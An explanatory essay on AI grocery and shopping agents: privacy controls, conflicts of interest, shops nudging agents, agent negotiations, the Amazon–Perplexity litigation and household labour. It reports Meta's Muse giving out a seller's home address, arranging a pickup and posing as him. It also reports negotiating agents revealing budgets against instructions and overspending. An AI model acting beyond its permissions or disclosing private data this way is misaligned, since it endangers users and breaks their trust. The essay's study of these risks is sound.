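An agent also has to decide when to ask before using personal information. It may see addresses, account details and old orders on the pages it visits, and asking about each detail would make it useless. For *PrivWeb*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 users of agents that operate computers and websites. Many had little idea what data the agents collected. They wanted more say over it but didn't want to manage everything themselves. One called it "exhausting to repeatedly specify my needs" only to have the software ignore them.

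PrivWeb, the researchers' add-on, highlights private information on a page and uses a language model on the user's device to hide it from the agent. It protects less sensitive details by default and shows a control that the user can change without stopping the task. For highly sensitive information, it pauses the agent until the user chooses "Allow" or "Deny". As in Horvitz's rule, whether to interrupt the user with a question depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

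Fourteen people compared PrivWeb with two other versions, one that gave no notice or control and one that gave notice but no control, on tasks that included shopping and travel. With PrivWeb, they felt their privacy was at less risk and were more satisfied, without more mental effort. The test was small and measured how safe people felt, which may differ from how safe their data was.

An agent buying groceries would rarely need to ask the family before sharing their information. The shop needs the delivery address every week, so the family could give permission once for all orders. It would be worth asking them if a shop wanted a date of birth for an order of wine, or health information in return for a discount.

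Such a system also has to recognise sensitive information. PrivWeb's average accuracy was 75%, although it correctly identified every address and every item of health information in the test. A false alarm delays the user by a few seconds. If the software misses something, the agent can read it without asking, and a user who has come to expect a pause may assume from the lack of one that the page contains nothing private.

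## Whose interests does the agent serve when it deals with shops and suppliers?

A family may want a shopping agent to find cheap food that everyone will eat, while the company behind the agent may earn more if the basket is bigger or contains particular brands. Experiments suggest that a shop can steer an agent quite easily, even another company's agent. It is hard to tell from outside whether a company has built its agent to favour its own sales, because choosing a slightly dearer product is rarely an obvious mistake.

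### The 60p tin and the 90p tin

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. It arises when one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose interests differ and whose work is hard to check. With a shopping agent, the company that supplies the software has interests that differ from the household's.

Suppose a family's shopping list says "tinned tomatoes", and the shop's assistant can choose a tin for 60p or one for 90p. The shop makes 10p on the cheaper tin and 30p on the more expensive one, plus 5p from the manufacturer each time the assistant sells the more expensive tin. If the assistant picks that tin, the family spends 30p more and the shop earns 25p more. Twenty choices like this a week would cost the family £6, or about £310 a year. The family would probably never notice, since the more expensive tomatoes may well taste better.

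The two sides' interests don't always conflict. A supermarket often makes more on its own brand than on a famous one, even though the customer pays less for it. The shop also wants the family to come back next week.

Still, some companies openly advertise agents as a way to sell more. Bartholomew (2026), in *What we lose when AI does our shopping*, notes that the software firm Salesforce promotes agents that can "effortlessly upsell". Mastercard reports that its shopping assistant turns visitors into buyers at a rate 15% to 20% higher than ordinary search does. The higher rate could reflect persuasion, useful suggestions or who chooses to use the assistant, as could the larger baskets that Walmart and Instacart report.

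How a company makes its money affects which conflicts are likely:

| | Shop's or delivery firm's agent | General AI company's agent | Agent the user pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible income | Sales, own brands, advertising | Subscriptions, advertising, commission | The user's fee |
| What it can compare | Usually one shop's products | Any shop that lets it in | Any shop that lets it in |
| Main advantage | Live stock data | Comparison between shops | Least reason to favour a seller |
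| Main risk | Dearer or sponsored products | Favouring shops that pay commission | Hidden commission, or too little searching |

Paying for an agent removes the conflict of interest only if the company earns nothing else from the purchase. Even then, a company that charges a flat monthly fee saves money on computing if its agent checks two shops instead of six. Free services have a conflict because their income comes from elsewhere, as with energy-switching firms that rely on suppliers' commission. Tariff Agent's users seem to have understood this risk when they asked for a government or independent owner.

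### Comparing prices and reading the terms

An agent that put the user first could be very useful. Comparing 40 items at four supermarkets means looking up 160 prices, which hardly anyone would do for a weekly shop. If the basket costs £95 at the usual shop and £88 at another that charges £3 more for delivery, an agent that checked both and ordered from the cheaper one would save the family £4.

Bartholomew also says agents can track discounts over time, go through thousands of reviews, and read the terms of service and privacy policies that shoppers tend to skip. An agent could warn a family that a free delivery trial will become a paid subscription, or that a shop won't refund chilled food. If enough households used agents like this, shops would have less to gain from raising prices that few customers check.

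A shop's own assistant can do some of this, but it has little reason to mention that the same basket is cheaper elsewhere.

### Agents in a supermarket full of nudges

An outside agent has no stake in a shop's profits, but it has to use a website that the shop designed. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily such a site can steer an agent. The researchers sent 3,600 agents, based on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to a simulated online supermarket to buy a few missing products for a meal with friends. Each agent chose one of two products in each of six categories: tomatoes, bananas, bread, coffee beans, milk and pasta.

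The shop showed a third of the agents both products in each pair neutrally. For another third, it preselected one product, though the agent could change the selection. For the rest, it displayed a message that one product had the highest customer satisfaction in its category. The preselection and the message are nudges, design features that influence a choice without removing any options. Half of the agents in each group had extended step-by-step reasoning switched on.

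| What the shop displayed | Chose the target product, reasoning off | Chose the target product, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Both products neutrally | About 50% | About 50% |
| The target already selected | 92% | 86% |
| The target as the customers' favourite | 96% | 98% |

The researchers made each product the target for half of the agents, so a general preference for one product would cancel out and still give 50%. If an agent preferred one coffee when the shop displayed both neutrally, the nudge had to overcome that preference whenever the other coffee was the target.

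Reasoning made agents better at resisting preselected products but not claims of popularity. In Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, it cut the share of preselected products the agents kept from 84% to 48%. In OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.4-mini, it raised the share of agents that followed the customer-satisfaction message from 91% to 99%. Both nudges influenced the agents more than they had influenced people in the experiment that Halimeh and colleagues adapted.

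The agents were told to select "your preferred product" but weren't given a budget, a favourite brand or anybody's diet. With so little information, following the satisfaction message and buying what other customers liked is sensible, and many people would do the same for a friend. Keeping a product only because the shop had already selected it is harder to defend.

The experiment doesn't show how agents behave when they know what a household wants. A family that specifies a brand and size leaves the shop much less room for influence than one that writes "coffee". The risk is therefore greatest for products the family doesn't care about, which may be the ones it hands over. Suppose a shop preselects the more expensive of two options for each of 40 such products, with an average price difference of 30p. An agent that would otherwise pick the more expensive option half the time now picks it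 92% of the time, which adds about £5 to the bill.

The researchers also randomised the products' positions, so their results don't show whether agents favour whichever comes first. They cite an earlier experiment by one of them, Bösch, in which agents were swayed by a decoy, an unattractive option that makes a similar one look better. Neither experiment shows how an agent would weigh a clear price difference against a nudge.

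### Advertising that ends up in the basket

A person scrolling through yoghurts can ignore the sponsored one, but an assistant that fills the basket can order it before the customer has seen any alternatives. Grocery assistants can already carry advertising, and a company could charge brands for a better chance of having its assistant pick their yoghurt.

Brands can also try to influence other companies' agents through the product page. The experiment suggests that a satisfaction badge would be a good investment. The agents relied on what the shop displayed, so a false badge would probably have worked as well as an accurate one.

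Some advertising helps the customer, such as a notice that a product the family already buys is half price this week. Advertising becomes a problem when the user can't tell why the agent chose something. A line in the basket such as "Sponsored, 90p; nearest unsponsored alternative, 60p" would show how much more the sponsored product costs and take a second to read.

### Haggling with a shop's agent

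Supermarkets don't usually haggle, but haggling over larger purchases could become practical if buyers and sellers both use agents. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had nine language models negotiate with each other over the prices of 50 products, which were electronic devices, vehicles and properties. Each model played both buyer and seller. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the estimated wholesale cost. The buyer had one of five budgets, from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price, and the two agents could bargain for up to 30 rounds.

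Users of weaker models did worse on both sides. The researchers took DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed:

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount for the buyer | Effect of the weaker agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 6.1% | None |
| Weak | Strong | 3.0–5.1% | The buyer pays about 1–2% more |
| Strong | Weak | 11.3–17.4% | The seller receives about 7–14% less |

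The average price in these deals was between about $1.2 million and $1.5 million, depending on the pairing, so property purchases must largely determine the payment percentages. All nine models are also old now. The finding that some agents bargain better than others will probably hold for longer than the exact figures.

A better agent helped sellers more than buyers. Switching the buyer's model changed the average discount by only 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while switching the seller's model changed it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. If this holds for newer models, a household can't fully protect itself by paying for a better agent, because the shop's choice of agent matters more.

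How a household sets a spending limit could matter too. Agents bargained less when their budgets were generous, and average discounts differed by almost nine points between budget levels. Part of that gap is unavoidable, since an agent that can't afford the retail price has to get a discount or walk away. But some agents with large budgets paid more than the retail price, often after the seller asked about their budget and they revealed it, despite instructions to disclose it only if necessary.

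Agents sometimes overspent when their budget was below the retail price, but no model exceeded a budget at or above it. Across all budget levels, the share of deals that went over budget ranged from 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.8% for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. People with the least money to spare would be most at risk. A household could reduce both problems by having its payment service enforce the limit without telling the agent what it is.

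### The buyer outside Matt Robb's building

In September 2026 Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, asked Meta's Muse to help sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Sataua (2026) reports in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* that Muse accepted an offer, gave the buyer Robb's home address and arranged a pickup without Robb's knowledge. Robb was out when the buyer arrived, but Muse replied "Yep, I'm here!" from his account.

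The buyer, Usman, had brought his wife and daughter and waited about twenty minutes. Robb had entered the address as a pickup point but said he never gave Muse permission to share it with buyers, according to IT之家's *Meta AI智能体Muse被指未经许可泄露用户住址，擅自约买家上门交易* (2026), which retells a Guardian report. Robb told Usman that Muse had not asked him about the visit.

Soon afterwards, Sood wrote that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used ones it already had (*This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, 2026). Robb later said that a standing setting for Marketplace messages had let Muse arrange the visit (EconoTimes, *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies*, 2026). He had expected another request for approval first. Meta executive David Singleton said that in other reports of this kind, the company had found that Muse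 was following users' direct instructions.

Both sides could be right. A buyer who agrees to collect a keyboard will ask where to go, so permission to handle messages can easily seem to include permission to give the address, but most people would treat these as separate decisions. Similarly, a family that lets an agent "sort out the delivery" may not be giving it permission to tell the driver that the house will be empty until Sunday.

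Robb was selling something, not buying groceries, and a supermarket needs a customer's address anyway. But an agent might also know the family's budget, medical conditions and holiday plans, which the supermarket doesn't need. The negotiation experiment shows one way that sharing such information could cost a family money.

The company behind the agent also receives a lot of data. In Sataua's article, Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto warns that an agent with access to a credit card account can read every past transaction within a second. Withdrawing access later doesn't take back what the agent has already read. OpenAI lets people stop its Dots agents from sharing memories with ChatGPT, but this doesn't automatically delete information Dots has already received. Users can ask the company to delete personal data.

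### Can a shop keep an agent out?

An agent can compare prices only at shops that allow it access. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser with an agent that can shop for its user. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) quotes Amazon's argument that this was trespass, even if it "involves code rather than a lockpick". Perplexity called Amazon's threats bullying and a danger to user choice.

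Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of its site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Amazon said Perplexity's Comet shopped from customers' logged-in accounts without identifying itself. On March 9, 2026, a district court issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity under federal and California anti-hacking laws, but an appeals court put the order on hold.

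On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*. The hacking laws apply to someone who "accesses" a computer without permission. Comet runs on the user's computer, sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions from them, but those servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the user was accessing Amazon with the help of a tool. They also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary shoppers criminally liable for helping Perplexity.

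The Knight First Amendment Institute and civil liberties groups had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the laws at issue, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court rejected another Amazon bid to block Perplexity on September 10.

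The court limited its ruling to the meaning of "access" in these laws and to the evidence about Comet, so the ruling doesn't give users a general right to use an agent in a shop. The court said that Amazon could still set terms of service for its users, and it left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways for its agent's actions. The reasoning may not protect Muse, which, as Sataua notes, runs on a dedicated cloud computer rather than the user's own machine.

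Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon began blocking Muse on September 20, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Muse's users saw a message saying that continued access by an unauthorised agent would break conditions they had agreed to. The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and relied on contract law. Relying on contract terms could make things more awkward for customers, because if the user is the one accessing the shop, the user may also be the one breaking its terms.

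Amazon blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, citing security, privacy and transparency (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can use passwords and payment methods without seeing them. Amazon also complains that outside agents bypass its personalised pages. That may inconvenience customers who find those pages useful, but it also deprives Amazon of a chance to influence what they buy.

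In the Perplexity case, Amazon argued that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery option. The judges found its evidence of harm to customer goodwill weak and its evidence of security risks not much stronger.

Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* reports that Amazon restricted several rivals' bots in August 2025. It also describes "Buy For Me", one of Amazon's own agents, which buys from other companies' websites. By Amazon's principle, those companies should be able to refuse its agent too.

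Other companies see agents as a source of customers. Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, reports that Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, welcomed Muse. Because retailers are divided over agents, a household may get a price comparison that leaves out one of the biggest sellers. An agent should at least list the shops it couldn't check, because the lowest price it found may be well above the lowest available.

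### Who pays for a wrong order?

If the shop sends exactly what the agent ordered, the customer will usually have to pay. Since 2000, American federal law has accepted that software can form a contract, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

Existing consumer law gives some protection, but less for groceries than for most other goods:

| Problem | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
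|---|---|---|---|
| The customer doesn't want goods bought online | No general federal right to return them | Usually 14 days to cancel, but not for food that spoils quickly | The same as in the EU |
| The goods are faulty or not as described | A claim against the shop, mainly under state law | A claim against the shop | A claim against the shop, with less time to reject fresh food |
| The customer did not authorise the payment | Usually a refund, with some exceptions | Usually a refund | Usually a refund |

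The 14-day rule comes from the EU's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011, which Britain put into its own regulations in 2013 and kept after leaving the EU. It would help a family whose agent bought ten boxes of washing powder, though they might have to pay to return them. It probably wouldn't cover food that spoils quickly, such as salad.

Payment rules focus on whether the customer authorised the payment, not on whether the purchase was sensible. Matt Smith checked out his own basket, so he would have had trouble arguing that he hadn't authorised the 72 eggs. A customer who approves a basket without reading it can therefore find it hard to get the money back by claiming the payment was unauthorised.

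A customer who authorises purchases in advance is in a less certain position. If the weekly limit is $150 and the agent spends $149 on unwanted eggs, the payment is within its authority. If it spends $200, the customer has a much better case, particularly if the payment company was supposed to enforce the limit.

Under American debit-card rules, a payment generally doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave the card or code to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. These rules were written for people. Banks could treat an agent like a person who had borrowed the card, and the customer might then have to bear the loss. They could also treat it as a tool, as the Ninth Circuit did under the hacking laws, and say that the customer made the payment.

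The customer could instead seek compensation from the company that supplied the agent, but the company's terms may limit what it has to pay. In the EU and Britain, unfair terms don't bind consumers, so the company can't use its terms to exclude every kind of liability. British law also requires businesses to provide paid services with reasonable care and skill, which may give a paying user a clearer claim than someone with a free agent. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers software that causes injury, so it could apply if an agent ordered food that triggered an allergic reaction, but it doesn't cover money wasted on unwanted groceries.

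Courts have had little chance to apply any of this to shopping agents. The Ninth Circuit noted that there was almost no case law on who is responsible for what an AI agent does. Most grocery mistakes involve too little money to justify a lawsuit, so a family will depend on the refund policies of the shop and the agent's supplier.

### Loyalty, disclosure and choice

A duty of loyalty would require the company behind an agent to put the user's interests ahead of its own, as the law already requires of trustees and lawyers. In the tomato example, the company couldn't favour the 90p tin in return for payment from its maker. But a court would have to decide what the user's interests were. A parent who asks for a cheap, healthy basket that the children will eat has given three instructions that may conflict. It would also be hard to prove disloyalty from one tin of tomatoes, so a regulator would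 need records of thousands of choices. The duty could also make it less profitable to offer agents free of charge, leaving poorer households with fewer options.

Disclosure is a milder remedy. Bartholomew points out that recommendation systems have had undisclosed conflicts of interest before, and that the EU has delayed its proposed disclosure framework for automated decisions. American lawmakers are considering bills that would make companies reveal how they trained their models, but shoppers still wouldn't learn from this who had paid to have a coffee put in their basket. EU law already bans undisclosed paid placement in online search results, but it may be unclear whether a basket filled by an agent counts as search results.

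The usual objection to disclosure is that people don't read it, and someone who uses an agent to save time is probably even less likely to. Halimeh and colleagues suggest labels that software can read, so that an agent can recognise a preselected product or a popularity badge and give it less weight. But recognising a nudge may not be enough to resist it, and a shop that profits from preselecting the more expensive coffee has little reason to label the preselection voluntarily. The researchers also want developers to publish standard tests of how easily nudges influence their agents, which would let buyers compare agents without understanding each one.

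*Delegation Rights* proposes a right to choose one's agent, which would stop shops from forcing customers to use the shop's own assistant. Price comparison would benefit most from this protection. Amazon's objections about security and stored passwords are reasonable in principle, since a badly made agent could expose a customer's account. A small grocer may also be unable to cope with thousands of agents checking its prices every hour.

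A compromise would let shops refuse particular agents for specific reasons, such as fraud or excessive traffic, and require agents to identify themselves. Identification alone would mostly help the shops. Perplexity chose not to identify Comet to Amazon, and the Ninth Circuit observed that identifying it would have allowed Amazon to block it.

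## What does delegation change for the people who share a home?

In many homes, one person will set up the shopping agent, tell it what to buy and approve the order, but everyone will eat the food. Homes with smart lights and voice assistants already work this way. In *User Perceptions and Experiences with Smart Homes*, Schulz, Youssef and colleagues (2024) studied 35 people in 16 such homes and distinguished primary users, who buy, set up and control the devices, from secondary users, who live with that setup.

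The primary user of a smart home is usually a man. Aagaard (2022) interviewed 26 people in 15 Danish smart homes for *When Smart Technologies Enter Household Practices*, and men did most or all of the setup. One couple's voice assistant allowed only one owner, so John could configure it and his wife, Connie, could not. He had programmed it to call him "Lord and Master", though he had also designed the home's bedtime routine around Connie's joint pain. Aagaard found most of these households through Facebook groups for enthusiasts, where only men replied, so the pattern is probably weaker elsewhere. With groceries, the person in charge is more likely to be whoever already plans the meals.

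### One dinner, three people

Suppose Priya orders her family's food through an agent. Her partner, Tom, has stopped eating meat. Their seven-year-old, Ella, refuses lentils, and the week's budget has £10 left for Friday's dinner. Here is how each of them might rate four dinners, from 0 to 10:

| Dinner | Cost | Tom | Ella | Priya, who cooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken pasta | £8 | 0 | 9 | 7 |
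| Lentil curry | £5 | 9 | 1 | 7 |
| Pasta, with chicken cooked separately | £9 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Vegetarian sausages and mash | £11 | 7 | 8 | 7 |

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of choice mathematically. The agent first rules out any option that breaks a fixed rule. For each remaining option, it multiplies the benefit to each person by a weight for how much that person's wishes count, then adds up the results. It picks the option with the highest total.

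If £10 is a fixed limit, it rules out the sausages. An agent that considers only Tom and Ella, the two with complaints, will pick the pasta with separate chicken (14 points), which leaves Priya with an extra pan and more work. If the agent counts Priya equally, it will pick the curry by 17 points to 16, which Ella won't eat. If everyone must get something they will eat, Priya has the extra pan again.

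The sausages have the highest total whether or not Priya is included, and they cost only £1 too much. The agent would help most by asking for another £1, but it has to know whom to ask.

It also needs to know who is home on Friday, who is cooking, and whether Tom's diet is a conviction or a two-week experiment. If the family shares one account, it needs to know who sent each message, because "no more lentils" means something different from Ella than from her father. Then it needs rules about who can overrule whom. These might suit Priya's family:

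| Rule | Who sets it | Who can relax it |
|---|---|---|
| An allergy | The person, or a parent for a child | Only the same person or parent |
| An adult's diet | That adult | That adult |
| A child's dislike | The child | Either parent |
| The weekly budget | Both adults | Either adult up to £5, both beyond that |
| How much cooking a meal needs | Whoever cooks that night | The same person |

Families would easily forget the last rule, because the cook may not think of extra work as a preference the agent should know about.

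An agent can settle some conflicts between household members without choosing whose request to follow. *MAP* (2025), which proposes a way for AI systems to serve several users, gives the example of a household robot. One person asks it to keep the kitchen counter clear because the sealant is new, and another, who doesn't know this, asks it to put the groceries there. Telling the second person about the sealant would be enough.

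Current models can follow explicit rules about whose instructions count, but not reliably. Yang and colleagues tested 26 of them in simulated offices, where senior employees' instructions took priority. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 94% of instructions correctly when people's requests were compatible and 87% when they conflicted. The models also had to arrange meetings, probably the task most like finding an evening when everyone can come to dinner, and the best model succeeded 80% of the time.

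Neither partner in a couple is the other's boss, and the researchers don't recommend ranking people by seniority. They warn that a model without a clear rule may favour whoever sounds most assertive, which at home could be, for example, the person who complains most about meals.

Sharing an agent can also expose secrets, such as a birthday present or a partner's pregnancy test. In tests that included people lying about what they were allowed to see, Claude Sonnet 5's score for protecting restricted information fell from 99.7 to 91.1 out of 100 over ten rounds of conversation. People who live together also know far better than strangers what to ask the agent.

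*Plural Voices, Single Agent* (2025) describes AgoraNest, an agent built for several members of a household. One participant wanted to lock some settings so that a sister couldn't change them. In a short survey about the app, volunteers reported fewer conflicts at home and said they were very satisfied, but the survey can't show whether the agent settled their disagreements fairly.

### Who does the thinking now

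Daminger used the 2019 interviews to identify the four stages of cognitive household labour and who did each one. In 26 of the 32 different-sex couples, the woman did more of this work overall, according to the Behavioral Scientist article. Women were especially likely to anticipate needs and monitor results. Couples more often shared the work of identifying options, and they usually made the decision together.

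When couples chose a daycare centre, both parents could explain the choice, but the woman had nearly always started the search and drawn up a shortlist before inviting her husband to visit the finalists. The participants were college-educated, married parents of young children, and most were white or Asian, so the proportions may differ in other homes.

Partners also disagree about who does the work. *Mothers report taking the brunt of household mental load* (Reynolds, 2025) describes an American study in which the average mother reported handling 7 out of 10 household tasks and the average father 4.5. These figures add up to more than ten, so some parents may be overestimating their share or counting shared tasks.

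Both partners in all 415 Italian couples took part, so Barigozzi and colleagues could compare their answers directly. Among the women, 55% said they were mainly or solely responsible for organising household tasks, but only 43% of the men said this of their partner. In 27% of couples, the woman reported more responsibility than her partner attributed to her, and in 9% she reported less.

Among people in paid work, 41% of women and 10% of men also said they thought about organising the household "very often" or "always" while working. Men tended to be more satisfied with the arrangement when their partner did the organising, so they have little reason to change it.

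These couples all had children under 11 and lived in one Italian region. Still, their disagreement matters for studies of agents at home, because a partner who doesn't notice the planning may not notice the work of supervising an agent either. Researchers should therefore ask both partners whether an agent has helped.

### Relief or more to supervise?

An agent could relieve the person who does most of this thinking, or it could make that person its supervisor. Daminger's findings give some reason to expect the second outcome. Today's grocery agents mostly help identify options, a task couples already tend to share. Someone still has to do much of the anticipating and monitoring, and that work falls mostly to women.

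A better agent might notice by itself that the rice is running out, and that would relieve the person who usually does. Much depends on whose work the agent replaces. Suppose Priya spends five hours a week planning and organising and Tom spends two, and supervising an agent takes Priya one hour:

| | Priya's hours | Tom's hours |
|---|---|---|
| Without an agent | 5 | 2 |
| The agent replaces three of Priya's hours | 3 | 2 |
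| The agent replaces both of Tom's hours | 6 | 0 |

The agent reduces the family's total work in both cases, but in the second, Priya does more than before. UTS's *Who really benefits from smart tech at home* (2025) describes something similar in a household without an agent. Hugo saw that his wife was stressed while cooking and tried to help by installing a smart clock to manage her timers, but she still did the cooking.

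The most direct evidence comes from a study in Croatia, *Invisible Household Labour and Digital Solutions*, in which Klasnić, Dremel and colleagues asked five employed mothers to use ChatGPT for two weeks to help organise their households. The mothers were generally very satisfied and often said that it saved time and made daily planning easier. But they remained largely responsible for running the home, and one said that "nothing has changed" in relations between men and women.

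This supports both predictions to some extent, since a person can have less to do and still be the only one in charge. But the evidence is very limited, because all five women were highly educated, their partners took no active part, and two weeks is a short time for a couple to change its habits. ChatGPT helped them plan but didn't do the shopping. The study can't show how much supervision a shopping agent would add over a year.

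Meal kits show partial delegation over a longer period. Fraser, Love and colleagues (2025), in *Can Australian meal kits support food literacy and healthy family meal provisioning?*, interviewed 25 parents of young children, all but one of them mothers. Three-quarters had used the kits for more than a year. They all valued not having to think about what was for dinner. But they still compared discounts, switched companies and chose dishes the children would eat, so the researchers concluded that the kits had shifted the mental load rather than eliminating it. Shifting it may still help, because choosing meals on a quiet Sunday is easier than choosing them at six o'clock with a hungry toddler.

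Only a few of these parents said their partner had become more involved. One husband now cooked "every now and then" because he found the recipe cards easy to follow.

Technology occasionally moves a chore to someone else. In one of Aagaard's households, Adam had never watered the plants until he installed sensors that alerted him when to do it, and his wife now watered them only when he said they needed it. He also came to love vacuuming and mowing the lawn once robots were involved. In another home, adding technology gave Erik more of the technical jobs he already did, and he thought the couple's roles had "become more affirmed". Most participants said the division of housework hadn't changed. Partners may also disagree about whether setting up devices is housework. In a Norwegian study described by OsloMet, women tended to see it as the man's hobby.

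An agent that takes requests in ordinary language may be easier to share than a smart home, because neither partner has to be the household's technician if both can type "we're out of rice". Axios' *AI is triaging mothers' hidden labor* (2025) reports that the proportion of active ChatGPT users with typically feminine first names rose from 17.6% just after its release to 52.4% in June 2025.

But a tool that makes household planning easier won't necessarily lead men to do more of it, because they may already have the ability. In Behavioral Scientist's *The Cognitive Contradictions That Shape Who Runs the Household*, Daminger observes that men who struggled to anticipate problems at home often described doing well in jobs that required the same skill.

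In *Labor and love*, Daminger expects AI to become an excellent "Helper" in the home but not its "Manager". She argues that managing a home depends on understanding the people in it and on priorities that keep changing, so someone has to keep explaining them to the software. This is an opinion, and agents may get better at noticing such changes. The evidence so far suggests that an agent can make the organiser's work easier, but there is little sign that it leads the other partner to share that work.

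### Cooking skill, prices and variety

Of the possible long-term effects, the change in the variety of what people buy is the best measured, although the data come from online shopping, not agents. Chintala, Liaukonytė and Yang (2024), in *Browsing the Aisles or Browsing the App?*, compared about two million American shopping trips, some in person and some through Instacart. A household's successive Instacart baskets from the same shop had twice as many items in common as its baskets from shop visits. The Instacart baskets also contained 13% fewer fresh vegetables and 5–7% fewer impulse purchases, such as sweets and crisps. Households didn't make up the difference on other trips.

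*Online grocery baskets less varied than in-store carts* (Fleischman, 2023) reports an overall loss of variety of about 10%. The researchers suspect that Instacart's "Buy it again" feature contributes to the loss, but they couldn't see who used it. An agent that relies on past orders could make baskets even more repetitive. One that plans new dinners might make them more varied, as meal kits did for some of the Australian families. One mother began buying cabbage regularly after her son started eating it raw.

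Liaukonytė also warns that online shoppers may become less sensitive to price changes. This is plausible, but the study didn't test what people knew about prices. Chicago Booth's *Grocery Deliveries Help People Go Out and Shop More* describes research in which families who used delivery services made almost 9% more grocery trips in person, often for less essential items. An agent that did all the shopping could have a larger effect on price sensitivity, because someone who has forgotten what tinned tomatoes cost won't notice when it starts choosing a more expensive tin.

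The evidence on cooking skill is more encouraging. All of Fraser and colleagues' participants said that meal kits had taught them new techniques or improved their cooking, and one woman made risotto for the first time, having thought it was beyond her. However, almost all of them followed the recipes rigidly, so they got little practice at improvising a meal from what they had at home. The findings also rely on participants' own accounts rather than tests of skill, and an agent that ordered ready meals would give nobody any cooking practice.

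Some people will be glad to give up these skills. In Klasnić and colleagues' survey of 369 employed Croatian mothers, most of them highly educated, 58% were ready to use AI to track household supplies and 54% to write shopping lists. Barigozzi and colleagues found that women who did most of the organising tended to be less satisfied with how the couple divided it, which suggests that they don't find it fulfilling. An adult who stops planning meals can also start again, perhaps clumsily, if the agent becomes too expensive.

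There is more reason to worry about children, who may never learn to do what their parents have stopped doing. Sumpter, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of a Recipe Kit Scheme (BRITE Box)*, note that helping to prepare food may make children willing to eat a wider range of foods. Few of the Australian parents involved their young children in planning or cooking, mostly because of the time, the mess and worries about safety. Most chose dishes they thought the children would eat. Some children got excited about unpacking the box, and their parents thought this made them more willing to try the food.

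No study appears to have followed children who grew up with a shopping agent. One foreseeable problem is that an agent told that a five-year-old hates lentils may still avoid them when she is ten, whereas a parent in a shop might pick up a bag on impulse and try again. To prevent this, the agent could treat a child's dislikes as temporary and ask her every few months whether she wants to try lentils again.
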